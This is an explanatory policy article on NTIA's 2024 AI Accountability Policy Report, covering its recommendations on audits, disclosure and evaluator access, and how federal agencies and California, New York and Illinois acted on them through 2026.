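# What NTIA's March 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report concluded about disclosing audit findings

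## What the report is and what it recommended

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), on how to hold the companies that build and use AI systems to account. According to the report, the general public should receive some information about AI systems, while sensitive information might go only to groups trusted to safeguard it, including government. NTIA did not ask companies or auditors to publish every audit.

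That rule covers information about AI systems in general, including audit findings. NTIA applied the same reasoning to audits when it suggested a government registry of them, for which the government would have to weigh openness against the danger of showing attackers a system's weak points.

Ellen P. Goodman was the report's principal author and drafted it with NTIA staff. Most of the report concerns developers, the companies that design and create AI models or systems, and deployers, the companies that use those systems in a particular setting, such as a bank screening loan applicants. A deployer that adjusts a model for its own purposes also becomes a developer.

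### An adviser without power to regulate

By law, NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. Much of its work concerns broadband access and radio spectrum. In March 2024, it could study a question, consult the public and recommend a policy, but it could not write rules for AI companies, inspect them or fine them.

The report was not binding. Its recommendations were for the federal government, and each needed another agency, the White House or Congress to act on it. Goodman noted that some agencies already had the authority to require independent evaluations of AI systems in their own fields, while others might need new authority.

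Alan Davidson, who then headed NTIA, said the recommendations would let businesses, regulators and the public hold developers and deployers accountable. This left the work to others rather than to NTIA. In Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability*, Serena Oduro of the nonprofit Data & Society said the report could influence how agencies carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies might also adopt similar practices, though the report did not require them to.

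### The request for comment and who answered it

NTIA opened its inquiry on April 13, 2023, with a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023). It asked the public 34 questions, with replies due by June 12. The questions covered the purpose of accountability measures, existing models for them, which systems and companies they should cover, record-keeping and transparency, barriers to accountability, and the role of government.

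In Question 23, NTIA asked how developers, deployers and auditors should communicate audit results to different groups, whether reporting should follow a standard format within or across industries, and who should explain the results to the people affected. In other questions, it asked what keeps information from outside examiners and whether trade secrets or nondisclosure agreements hinder audits.

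NTIA considered limited disclosure from the start, noting in the background to its questions that an audit may be public or have "limited circulation, for example to regulators". As an example, it cited a District of Columbia bill that would have required companies to share audits of certain algorithmic systems with the District's attorney general.

According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the web version of the report's introduction, the agency received over 1,440 distinct comments, and an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 from organizations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry and its trade associations supplied about 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocacy groups about 37%, and academic and other research bodies about 15%. A few elected and other government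 officials also wrote.

The individuals and the organizations tended to write about different things. About 47% of the individuals objected that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. NTIA left that subject largely to the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, which were already studying it. On audits and disclosure, Goodman cited mostly organizations, and industry was the largest group among them.

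The commenters had all chosen to write in. Goodman described the areas of agreement as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments" but gave no count for most of them. The comments are therefore good evidence of which arguments existed and who made them, but not of how many companies or Americans wanted audit findings published.

### The accountability chain

Goodman treated accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". The chain has three links: information, evaluation and consequences.

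Information takes three forms. Documentation is the record a company keeps of its training data, design choices and tests. Disclosure is the information the company gives to the public, customers, researchers or regulators. Access lets an outsider examine the system directly, for example by running test inputs through it or inspecting its data, code or internal processes. Goodman called disclosure "push" and access "pull", and recommended a mix of the two, partly required and partly voluntary.

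Next, an evaluator uses this information to judge the system. The evaluator may ask whether the system does what the company claims or whether it meets criteria set by someone else.

The last link is a consequence, such as a court finding a company liable, a regulator enforcing a rule, or customers taking their business elsewhere. NTIA called information and evaluation "accountability inputs" because they feed into these consequences, and it concentrated on the inputs.

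Hiring software shows how the links connect. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants. The developer gives the employer a record of whose data it used for training, so the employer can check whether those people resemble its own applicants. An outside evaluator then compares the program's inputs and outputs and finds that it illegally ranks some groups lower. A regulator can then bring a case, a rejected applicant can sue, and other employers can refuse to buy the program. Without these consequences, the finding leads to change only if the developer or the employer chooses to act on it.

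NTIA wrote that "[d]isclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable". The effect of a disclosure depends on liability rules, regulation, and whether customers can use the information when they decide what to buy. One commenter, the AI company Generally Intelligent, warned that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy".

Disclosure is also of little use when each company decides what to include. Goodman compared the documents Meta published for two of its language models. For the first LLaMA model, Meta broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a collection of web text called CCNet. For Llama 2, it referred only to a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". An outsider cannot tell whether a sparse disclosure reflects the system itself or a decision to withhold information. NTIA proposed a standard format so that readers could compare systems.

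The chain helps explain how NTIA could favor accountability without favoring publication in every case. A finding has to reach someone who can act on it, and a regulator can act on a finding that is kept confidential. But lawsuits and market pressure depend largely on people outside government learning what the auditor found. The more findings stay with regulators, the more accountability depends on regulators being willing and able to use them.

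### Audits, red-teaming and internal assessments

An independent evaluation, in NTIA's usage, is any assessment of an AI system by an outside party. Audits and red-teaming are the main kinds.

Goodman defined an audit as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria" and reserved the word for independent work. A year earlier, NTIA's request for comment had also counted reviews by a company's own staff as audits. Under the narrower definition, a company's review of itself would not satisfy the audit requirements that NTIA recommended agencies adopt.

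Some audits only check whether a system performs as the company claims, within the limits the company has stated. These audits suit a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. Other audits apply outside criteria, regardless of what the company has claimed. They may test only for accuracy or unlawful discrimination, or they may extend to how the company manages every risk it has identified.

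Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. Testers use an adversary's methods to look for discriminatory outputs, unexpected behavior or ways the system could be misused. NTIA uses the term a little loosely. The report's glossary, which follows Biden's executive order, allows for red teams that work closely with the developer, but in the body of the report Goodman described red-teaming as the work of outside researchers. Companies also red-team their own systems, though red-teaming counts as independent evaluation only when outsiders do it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told NTIA that the people with red-teaming skills were then inside private AI laboratories.

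An internal assessment is a developer's or deployer's evaluation of its own system. NTIA wanted companies to make these assessments and expected outside evaluators to start from them. A company's staff can see everything relevant, and in 2024 internal methods were more mature than external ones. But a company may judge itself too leniently. Many internal assessments also stay private, and Goodman accepted that pressure to disclose them could make companies assess themselves less rigorously. The question of what to publish is therefore most pressing for independent evaluations, where an outsider has already seen the system and reached a view.

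### The eight recommendations

NTIA grouped its recommendations under three headings. The final chapter of the report sets them out more fully than the executive summary does.

Guidance:

1. Audits and auditors: federal agencies should work with stakeholders on guidelines for what an AI audit covers and how auditors conduct it, which would probably include certification for auditors.
2. Disclosure and access: agencies should work with stakeholders to improve standard disclosures, such as model cards (short documents on a model's uses, performance and data) and labels like those on food.
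3. Liability: agencies should work with stakeholders to recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI systems and where those rules need additions.

Support:

4. People and tools: agencies should invest in test datasets, computing power, tools for access to AI systems, skilled federal staff and international standards.
5. Research: agencies should conduct and fund research on evaluation methods, on ways to trace AI-generated content, and on tools that give evaluators access while protecting private data and sensitive parts of a model.

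Regulatory requirements:

6. Independent evaluations: agencies should use existing or new powers to require, "as needed", independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems, meaning those likely to harm people's rights or safety.
7. Capacity across sectors: the federal government should strengthen its ability to handle AI risks that cut across industries, for example by keeping national registries of high-risk systems and of audits.
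8. Contracting: the government should require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices for the AI they use in that work.

NTIA placed disclosure under guidance, recommending that agencies "work with stakeholders to improve" it. An agency could fully follow that recommendation by helping to design a good template that companies remain free to ignore. NTIA said this work could proceed without legislation, though legislation might speed it up. It placed independent evaluation of high-risk systems under regulatory requirements, recommending that agencies "require" it. On the face of the recommendations, NTIA was more willing to compel companies to undergo audits than to compel them to tell the public about their systems.

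Under the sixth recommendation, Goodman added that government may also need to require documentation and disclosure in specific sectors and settings. For federal purchasing, NTIA suggested that agencies prefer suppliers who provide enough documentation, access and freedom to evaluate, and seek commitments from contractors to use the standard disclosures. NTIA doubted that agencies could yet require audits for every high-risk system, because the auditing field was still immature.

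NTIA told policymakers not to hesitate to consider each of its eight recommendations separately, so a government could write the audit guidelines without ever requiring an audit.

The final chapter contains little about disclosing the findings themselves. In it, NTIA says auditors should disclose their methods and the criteria for their independence so that others can evaluate them, but it does not say they should publish their results. The closest it comes is proposing a registry of "disclosable" audits. The word implies that some audits would be left out, but NTIA did not define it.

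The executive summary and the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report both omit the adjective and mention only a registry of "AI system audits". The fact sheet also omits "as needed" from the sixth recommendation, so that agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems. Anyone who read only the fact sheet would expect a firmer audit requirement and a more open registry than NTIA recommended.

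## Required audits and access for independent evaluators

An audit produces findings only if the auditor can examine the system closely enough. NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluations in some cases and, less firmly, that government help evaluators get access.

### When agencies would require an evaluation

Under the sixth recommendation, federal agencies would require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed". An agency would judge a system's risk by how and where it is used, so the same image-recognition model might count as high-risk in a police force and low-risk in a photo album. Evaluators would examine some systems both before and after release, as they already did in some sectors. Checks after release matter because deployers adjust models and use them in unexpected ways. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA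 that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves in a particular setting.

Some agencies would need new powers first. Goodman cited the policy researcher Alex Engler, who wrote in 2023 that many agencies lacked the authority to make companies keep or hand over data, code and models, as well as the technical ability to audit them.

NTIA did not define exactly which systems are high-risk. Goodman wrote that doing so is difficult outside specific uses. She saw promise in the White House budget office's draft guidance, which listed types of AI that federal agencies should presume affect rights or safety, with exemptions depending on context. Davidson, NTIA's head, told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*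 (2024), he gave the example of systems that directly affect users' physical safety or health. Software that screens job applicants could also qualify because it can harm their rights.

The AI Accountability Policy Report recommends required audits more strongly in some parts than in others. Its chapter on evaluations calls audits "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and says agencies should require them for designated high-risk systems where they have the authority. The final chapter refers to requirements "in some situations" and to a possible delay. An agency could therefore cite the report to support either a broad or a narrow rule.

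Some commenters wanted companies to obtain a certificate or license before releasing a system. OpenAI supported licensing for future versions of the most capable foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt. Engine, which advocates for startups, warned that licensing could create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. NTIA thought it impractical to certify every AI system. It suggested further considering certification for certain high-risk systems and for sectors such as health care and finance, where a short delay could give accountability methods time to develop.

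### What an audit would cover

Goodman listed five subjects for an audit and said the list was not exhaustive:

- Claims: Is the system fit for its intended, likely or actual use? Do its performance and the company's controls match what the company says about them?
- Risk levels: Has the system reduced the risks to everyone it affects far enough to satisfy independent evaluators or suitable benchmarks?
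- Data quality: Do the data behind the system come from sound sources, and are they relevant and broad enough? Does the company manage them properly?
- Process controls: Did the company seek the views of workers, consumers and communities? Does it monitor the system and deal with new risks? Does someone with enough authority, and no direct part in building or running the system, review it?
- Communication: Did the company keep enough records for an evaluator to answer the other questions? Has it told people enough about the system, including in plain language? Can they question whether an output is justified? Does the company report harmful incidents to a shared database?

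Under the last heading, an auditor would check the company's own disclosures. Even if the audit went only to a regulator, the auditor could find that the company had told the public too little.

The AI Accountability Policy Report is less clear about how much of the list is compulsory. Its chapter on evaluations allows for audits that check only a company's claims, but its final chapter says an audit should apply substantive criteria "regardless of claims made". The difference matters because a company can pass a claims-only audit by promising very little.

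Several of the questions also depend on words such as "adequate" and "sufficient". Technical standards may not define them, because standards often cover how to measure a risk but not how much of it is acceptable. A standard for bias audits, for example, might need a limit on how much a system's performance may differ by race or gender. Goodman concluded that laws or regulations must set such limits.

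### Objections to required audits

Most of the opponents Goodman cited were industry groups, and many said auditors had no agreed standards to apply. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, argued that mature standards for judging bias and fairness in AI did not yet exist, and that required audits could be burdensome and violate intellectual property rights. Even the accounting firm PwC, which favored outside assurance, said the word "audit" conveys little about the work done unless it refers to accepted standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC usually take about three years to develop a standard, from first proposal to publication.

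There were also too few auditors. Databricks, a data and AI company, said the field was not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits. GovAI, a research organization, said only a few people and organizations could audit the most advanced models.

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center estimated the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", a burden that would fall hardest on small firms. Other commenters thought the cost manageable, and the Certification Working Group called it modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Protofect, another commenter, said costs vary widely with a company's size and the complexity of its data. Both sides may be right, since a cost that is minor for a large developer could stop a startup from releasing a product. NTIA gave no estimate of its own.

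BSA, a software trade association, proposed that government require companies to assess their own high-risk systems instead of hiring outside auditors. That would cost less and avoid the shortage of auditors, but companies would be judging their own systems.

Other critics feared that audits would achieve too little. In a 2023 article, Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued that rules based mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones.

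### NTIA's replies and the case for voluntary frameworks

NTIA accepted that some requirements might have to wait for the auditing field to mature, but it expected "forcing functions" to speed this up. If companies know they will need audits, more people have a reason to train as auditors and standards bodies have a reason to finish their work. Protofect told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law, clients or partners demand them.

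This is a reasonable answer to the shortage, but NTIA set no date or test for deciding when the field is ready, so an agency could accept the recommendation and still postpone the requirement indefinitely.

To increase the supply of evaluators, NTIA favored federal money for education, research and prizes. It also wanted the government to be able to evaluate systems itself, as a backstop if private auditors fell short. To hold down costs, Goodman collected four suggestions from commenters:

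- Share the work of developing audit standards, so that each industry does not pay for its own.
- Let auditors put specific questions to a company's data without obtaining all of it.
- Build on the checks that companies already make internally.
- Have trade associations or government help companies comply.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), objected to this approach the day NTIA published the report. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the center's senior policy analyst, Hodan Omaar, said the focus on regulation would not help the United States become a leading adopter of AI. Omaar wanted businesses to hire more developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar also called voluntary frameworks more adaptable and effective in a fast-changing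 field.

Voluntary frameworks are easier to revise than regulations, and rules written around immature methods could become outdated. But Omaar's short statement offered no evidence that voluntary frameworks reduce risk more effectively. Companies can also change voluntary practices to disclose less, as Meta did when it described Llama 2's training data in less detail than before, which NTIA criticized. NTIA kept a role for voluntary measures but advised against relying on them entirely, and said government should require some measures, depending on the risk.

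### How much access an evaluator needs

An outsider can test a public chatbot without the developer's help, but other evaluations depend on the developer's cooperation. Commenters told NTIA that lack of access was one of the chief barriers to AI accountability. NTIA said the level of access should depend on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

A researcher checking whether a lending system discriminates unlawfully may need only its inputs (the applicants' details) and outputs (the system's decisions). Evaluators call this "black box" access because they do not see how the system works inside. It can reveal a difference between groups, but finding the cause may require the training data or records of the developer's choices.

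Testing for dangerous misuse can require much more access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied dangerous capabilities in AI models, told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate what a criminal could do with a stolen model. Someone with the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, could retrain it for harmful purposes, so testing only the public version could understate the danger. The center also pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

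Evaluators may also need information about the company itself, such as how it made design decisions, who approved changes and what controls it applied after release. Without this information, an auditor could not answer the questions about process controls on Goodman's list.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Goodman cited the Act to show that lawmakers had treated researcher access as essential to holding platforms accountable. The Act is only a partial model for the United States because it does not cover AI developers in general. NTIA did not recommend that Congress copy it.

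### Three risks of access

Goodman named three main risks of giving outsiders access and discussed safeguards for each.

| Risk | Who bears it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Researchers | Safe harbors |
| Loss of trade secrets or weaker protection against misuse | Developers and deployers | Controlled interfaces, vetting and monitoring |
| Exposure of personal data | People whose data an evaluator sees | Limits on data collection, masking and other privacy tools |

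Researchers may face claims that they infringed copyright, broke a contract or violated a website's terms by collecting its data automatically. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the main federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may protect some of this research. Goodman noted that independent researchers still feared being sued.

A safe harbor would protect independent evaluators who met set conditions. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (AIPGWG, 2023) asked the government to consider narrow safe harbors to protect companies and researchers who take part in audits in good faith from undue liability and retaliation. Protection for companies is more controversial. Senator Dick Durbin told NTIA that lawmakers should resist efforts to exempt those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability for the harm they cause.

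Evaluators could expose a developer's trade secrets or weaken the controls that prevent misuse. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators work through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. GovAI suggested a research API with several levels of access, based on how much the developer trusts the researcher. Goodman also saw a need to vet researchers before they use certain components and to monitor them afterwards. She did not say who should do the vetting. If developers do it, they could turn away their critics.

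Audits can also put people's privacy at risk. To test a lending system for discrimination, a researcher may need personal information about loan applicants. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting less of this information, masking sensitive details before storing them, and following the rules of their institution's ethics board. Newer privacy tools can let them analyze data without seeing every record.

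NTIA endorsed "appropriate" access for eligible evaluators and a government role in providing it, but did not propose a general legal right of access. It called for more work on which levels of access and which safeguards evaluators need. It said only that safe harbor options "should be thoroughly examined", with input from affected people as well as from those who would be protected. Few commenters had addressed safe harbors.

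### When evaluators cannot publish

The terms of access can determine what the public learns from an evaluation. Goodman warned that companies might require red teams to sign nondisclosure agreements, which would limit what the teams could tell the public. A company could still fix the faults its red team found, but customers, journalists and injured people might never hear about them.

Researchers can test a public product from outside without the developer's permission, although they may risk a lawsuit. Evaluators who need access to the model's internals usually do need permission, and the developer can attach conditions to it. These evaluators may therefore be less free to publish their findings than outside researchers, even though they see more of the model.

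Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project, which works on tools for AI auditors, asked NTIA for safe harbors against "retaliation for the publication of unfavorable results". A company might respond to a bad result by withdrawing access or suing. A safe harbor limited to copyright and data collection would not prevent this, because a company could still enforce a nondisclosure agreement.

NTIA identified the problem with nondisclosure agreements but made no specific recommendation about them. Its closest proposal was that the government, as a buyer, prefer suppliers who allow "freedom to evaluate", but it did not say whether that includes freedom to publish. Its proposed registry of audits might not help either, because it would include only "disclosable" ones.

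### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that AI providers may be reluctant to hire independent and rigorous auditors.

Goodman found little dispute that a professional standard should define auditor independence. The Digital Services Act bars conflicts of interest between large platforms and their auditors, and takes into account other services the auditor provided to the platform in the previous 12 months. Some commenters wanted to use the definition from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate accounting. Others warned that an auditor can meet every formal test of independence and still depend financially on the client.

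Changing who pays would address that dependence more directly. Data & Society, a research nonprofit, suggested other sources of funding for audits. AIPGWG proposed that when a federal agency buys an AI system, it hire an independent evaluator at the same time. The evaluator's client would then be the agency, which would have its own reasons to want the faults found. NTIA supported public funding for the auditing field but did not recommend that companies stop paying their own auditors.

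Strict independence rules could make the shortage of auditors worse. Mozilla had told the European Commission that many likely auditors for the Digital Services Act had industry ties. Excluding those auditors may make audits slower and more expensive, while admitting them may make the findings less reliable. Goodman hoped that certification would produce more qualified auditors, though she warned that overly strict credential requirements could keep capable people out. She thought openness about an audit's goals and methods might be the most important check on its quality, with or without certification.

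## What happened to the recommendations after March 2024

By December 2026, the federal government had not fully carried out any of NTIA's main recommendations on audits and disclosure. It came closest on purchasing, where the Biden and Trump White Houses both set conditions for the AI that agencies buy. State legislatures, rather than federal agencies, required AI companies to publish safety information, and only Illinois required independent audits.

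| Recommendation | Nearest federal action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Audit guidelines | Draft guidance for developers, then a plan to help agencies test their own systems | Replaced by narrower work |
| Standard disclosures | Model cards from companies selling language models to the government | Carried out for some suppliers only |
| Required independent evaluations | Reviews inside agencies, then a voluntary audit pledge by six companies | Never begun as a general requirement for companies |
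| Registries | Public lists of agencies' own AI uses, which predate the report | No sign of an audit registry |
| Conditions on contractors | Purchasing rules in 2024, new ones in 2025 | Carried out in part, then replaced |

### The last ten months under Biden

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, one day after NTIA published its report. The memorandum was the final version of the draft guidance that Goodman had found promising, and it covered the government's own use of AI. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to assess and test any AI that affected people's rights or safety and have it independently evaluated. They had to stop using any AI that did not meet these requirements, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

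OMB used "independent" more loosely than NTIA did. It allowed another office in the same agency to do the evaluation, which NTIA would call an internal assessment, as long as that office had not been directly involved in developing the system.

The memo also required agencies to list their AI uses and identify which ones affected rights or safety. Trump had first ordered such lists in December 2020, so they did not originate with NTIA. The 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses. They resemble the registry of high-risk systems that NTIA suggested, but they leave out private companies' systems and were not designed to collect audit findings.

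In September 2024, OMB directed agencies in memorandum M-24-18 to write contracts that would get them enough information from suppliers to evaluate and manage the AI they bought. Most of the terms applied to purchases that agencies opened for bids on or after March 23, 2025. The Trump administration replaced the memo on April 3, 2025.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, and its new AI Safety Institute took on most of the work on evaluation methods. By late July 2024, agencies had completed every action due within 270 days of Biden's executive order, and the institute was seeking comments on draft guidelines for developers, according to Government Technology. The draft advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse their most capable models, measure that risk and be suitably open about it. It was not written for auditors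 and did not create the auditor certification that NTIA had expected.

The institute also began evaluating models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. With its British counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the two institutes published their findings that November and December. NTIA had wanted the government to be able to evaluate systems itself, and here a government body reported publicly on what it found using access the public lacked, although that access depended on the companies' consent.

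In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to it every quarter, including on the results of their red-teaming. The public would not have received these reports. The proposal was based on Biden's executive order and had not been finalized when he left office.

Most of this work carried out Executive Order 14110 rather than NTIA's advice. The recommendation on audit guidelines in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) included tasks the order had already given NIST. The overlap between the agencies' work and the report's recommendations therefore does not show that NTIA influenced the agencies.

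### What the Trump administration kept and replaced

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of promoting American leadership in AI. By late April, *Trump's first 100 days of tech and AI policy* (Axios, 2025) described the focus on AI safety as "all but dead in D.C."

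OMB nevertheless kept part of the Biden system. In April 2025, it replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test these systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them. They also needed a review by someone in the agency who had not been directly involved in developing the system. The inventories continued. The new administration revised these rules for government AI but did not extend them to private companies in general.

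A companion memo, M-25-22, replaced the purchasing rules. OMB put more weight on competition, avoiding dependence on one supplier and buying American AI, but still expected contracts to let agencies monitor the systems they bought. The new rules therefore kept part of the recommendation on contractors.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the role of testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NTIA's concerns had also included unlawful discrimination in lending and hiring.

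Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an "evaluations ecosystem", which resembles NTIA's language. Under the plan, NIST and CAISI would publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI for their own work. That guidance would cover part of what NTIA wanted from audit guidelines, but outside auditors would still lack agreed criteria for judging private companies.

CAISI did publish some findings in September 2025, when it criticized the performance and security of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI could examine them without DeepSeek's permission and had no access agreement to protect.

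Standard disclosures reappeared in federal purchasing requirements. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December, OMB told agencies to obtain documents from suppliers, including model, system or data cards. NTIA had named model cards as a standard disclosure to help many audiences compare systems, whereas OMB wanted them for the agency buying the model and did not require suppliers to publish them.

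The SANDBOX Act of September 2025 was the first bill from a Senate framework on AI leadership, according to BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). The bill would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, whereas NTIA had wanted agencies to use their existing powers more fully.

### NTIA's new task

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The Commerce Department was to identify these laws within 90 days, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

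NTIA's part concerned its $42.45 billion program that pays for internet connections through the states. Trump directed the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NTIA, to make states with burdensome AI laws ineligible for certain program money left over after they had paid to build networks, as far as federal law allowed. Less than two years earlier, NTIA had recommended that government require more of AI companies.

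Trump's order also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding, after Commerce had identified the state laws, on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, but the order did not specify what companies would disclose or to whom.

Trump also asked advisers for a legislative proposal. The administration released it in March 2026 as a seven-pillar framework and, in the first pillar, asked Congress to build on a law against publishing intimate images without consent, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

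### Draft bills and voluntary audits in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that came closer to NTIA's sixth recommendation. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that large developers would also have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks.

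In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it too would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

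Meanwhile, the White House relied on voluntary arrangements. An order reported in June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gained no power to approve or block a release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the White House's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" because the administration never set out the rules.

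Audits entered this policy on September 29, 2026, when Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior
- an internal team to check the controls
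- an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee everyone else's work

The external auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure that managers fix the problems the auditor finds. That could help if managers would prefer to ignore a finding. But the terms Mascellino described give neither regulators nor the public a right to the auditor's report, so a company could fulfill the accord without sending its audit to anyone outside. NTIA accepted limited circulation for sensitive findings, though it still included government among the recipients.

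Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In October, the federal task force overseeing the accord told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets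 First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The pledge creates demand for auditors, as NTIA had hoped its "forcing functions" would. It may do so less effectively than a legal requirement, since a company can abandon the pledge without breaking the law.

### The report's present status

NTIA appears to have neither used nor withdrawn the report. In April 2026, its website still had the executive summary and all eight recommendations, with no notice that they were out of date or no longer agency policy.

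Revoking Biden's executive order did not withdraw NTIA's report, which came from an inquiry the agency had opened six months before Biden signed the order. The recommendations had no legal force, so an administration that disagreed with them could ignore them without repealing anything.

In a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024), the AI audit firm BABL AI noted that the Trump administration had taken a different direction. The firm still called NTIA's report one of the most comprehensive federal efforts to define AI accountability. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in sustaining support for AI accountability.

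### Who sees the findings under three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws require developers to disclose some information to the public and other information to state officials, roughly as NTIA suggested. The laws cover a narrower set of systems than NTIA's high-risk category.

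| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports and risk summaries | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports and company registration details | Not required |
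| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, model reports and, from 2028, a redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and audit reports | Required every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not give the public a right to read the evaluators' own reports.

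California developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Outsiders can't get either through the state's public records law. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

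New York's amended law follows much the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Cooley (2026), another law firm, confirmed that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of developers' compliance programs.

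Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its own safety framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary from the technology supplier Carahsoft.

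This is closer to NTIA's claims-based audit than to an audit against outside criteria. The law requires the framework to address certain subjects, including cybersecurity and internal governance, so a developer cannot pass by promising nothing. But two companies could promise different levels of protection and both receive good reports.

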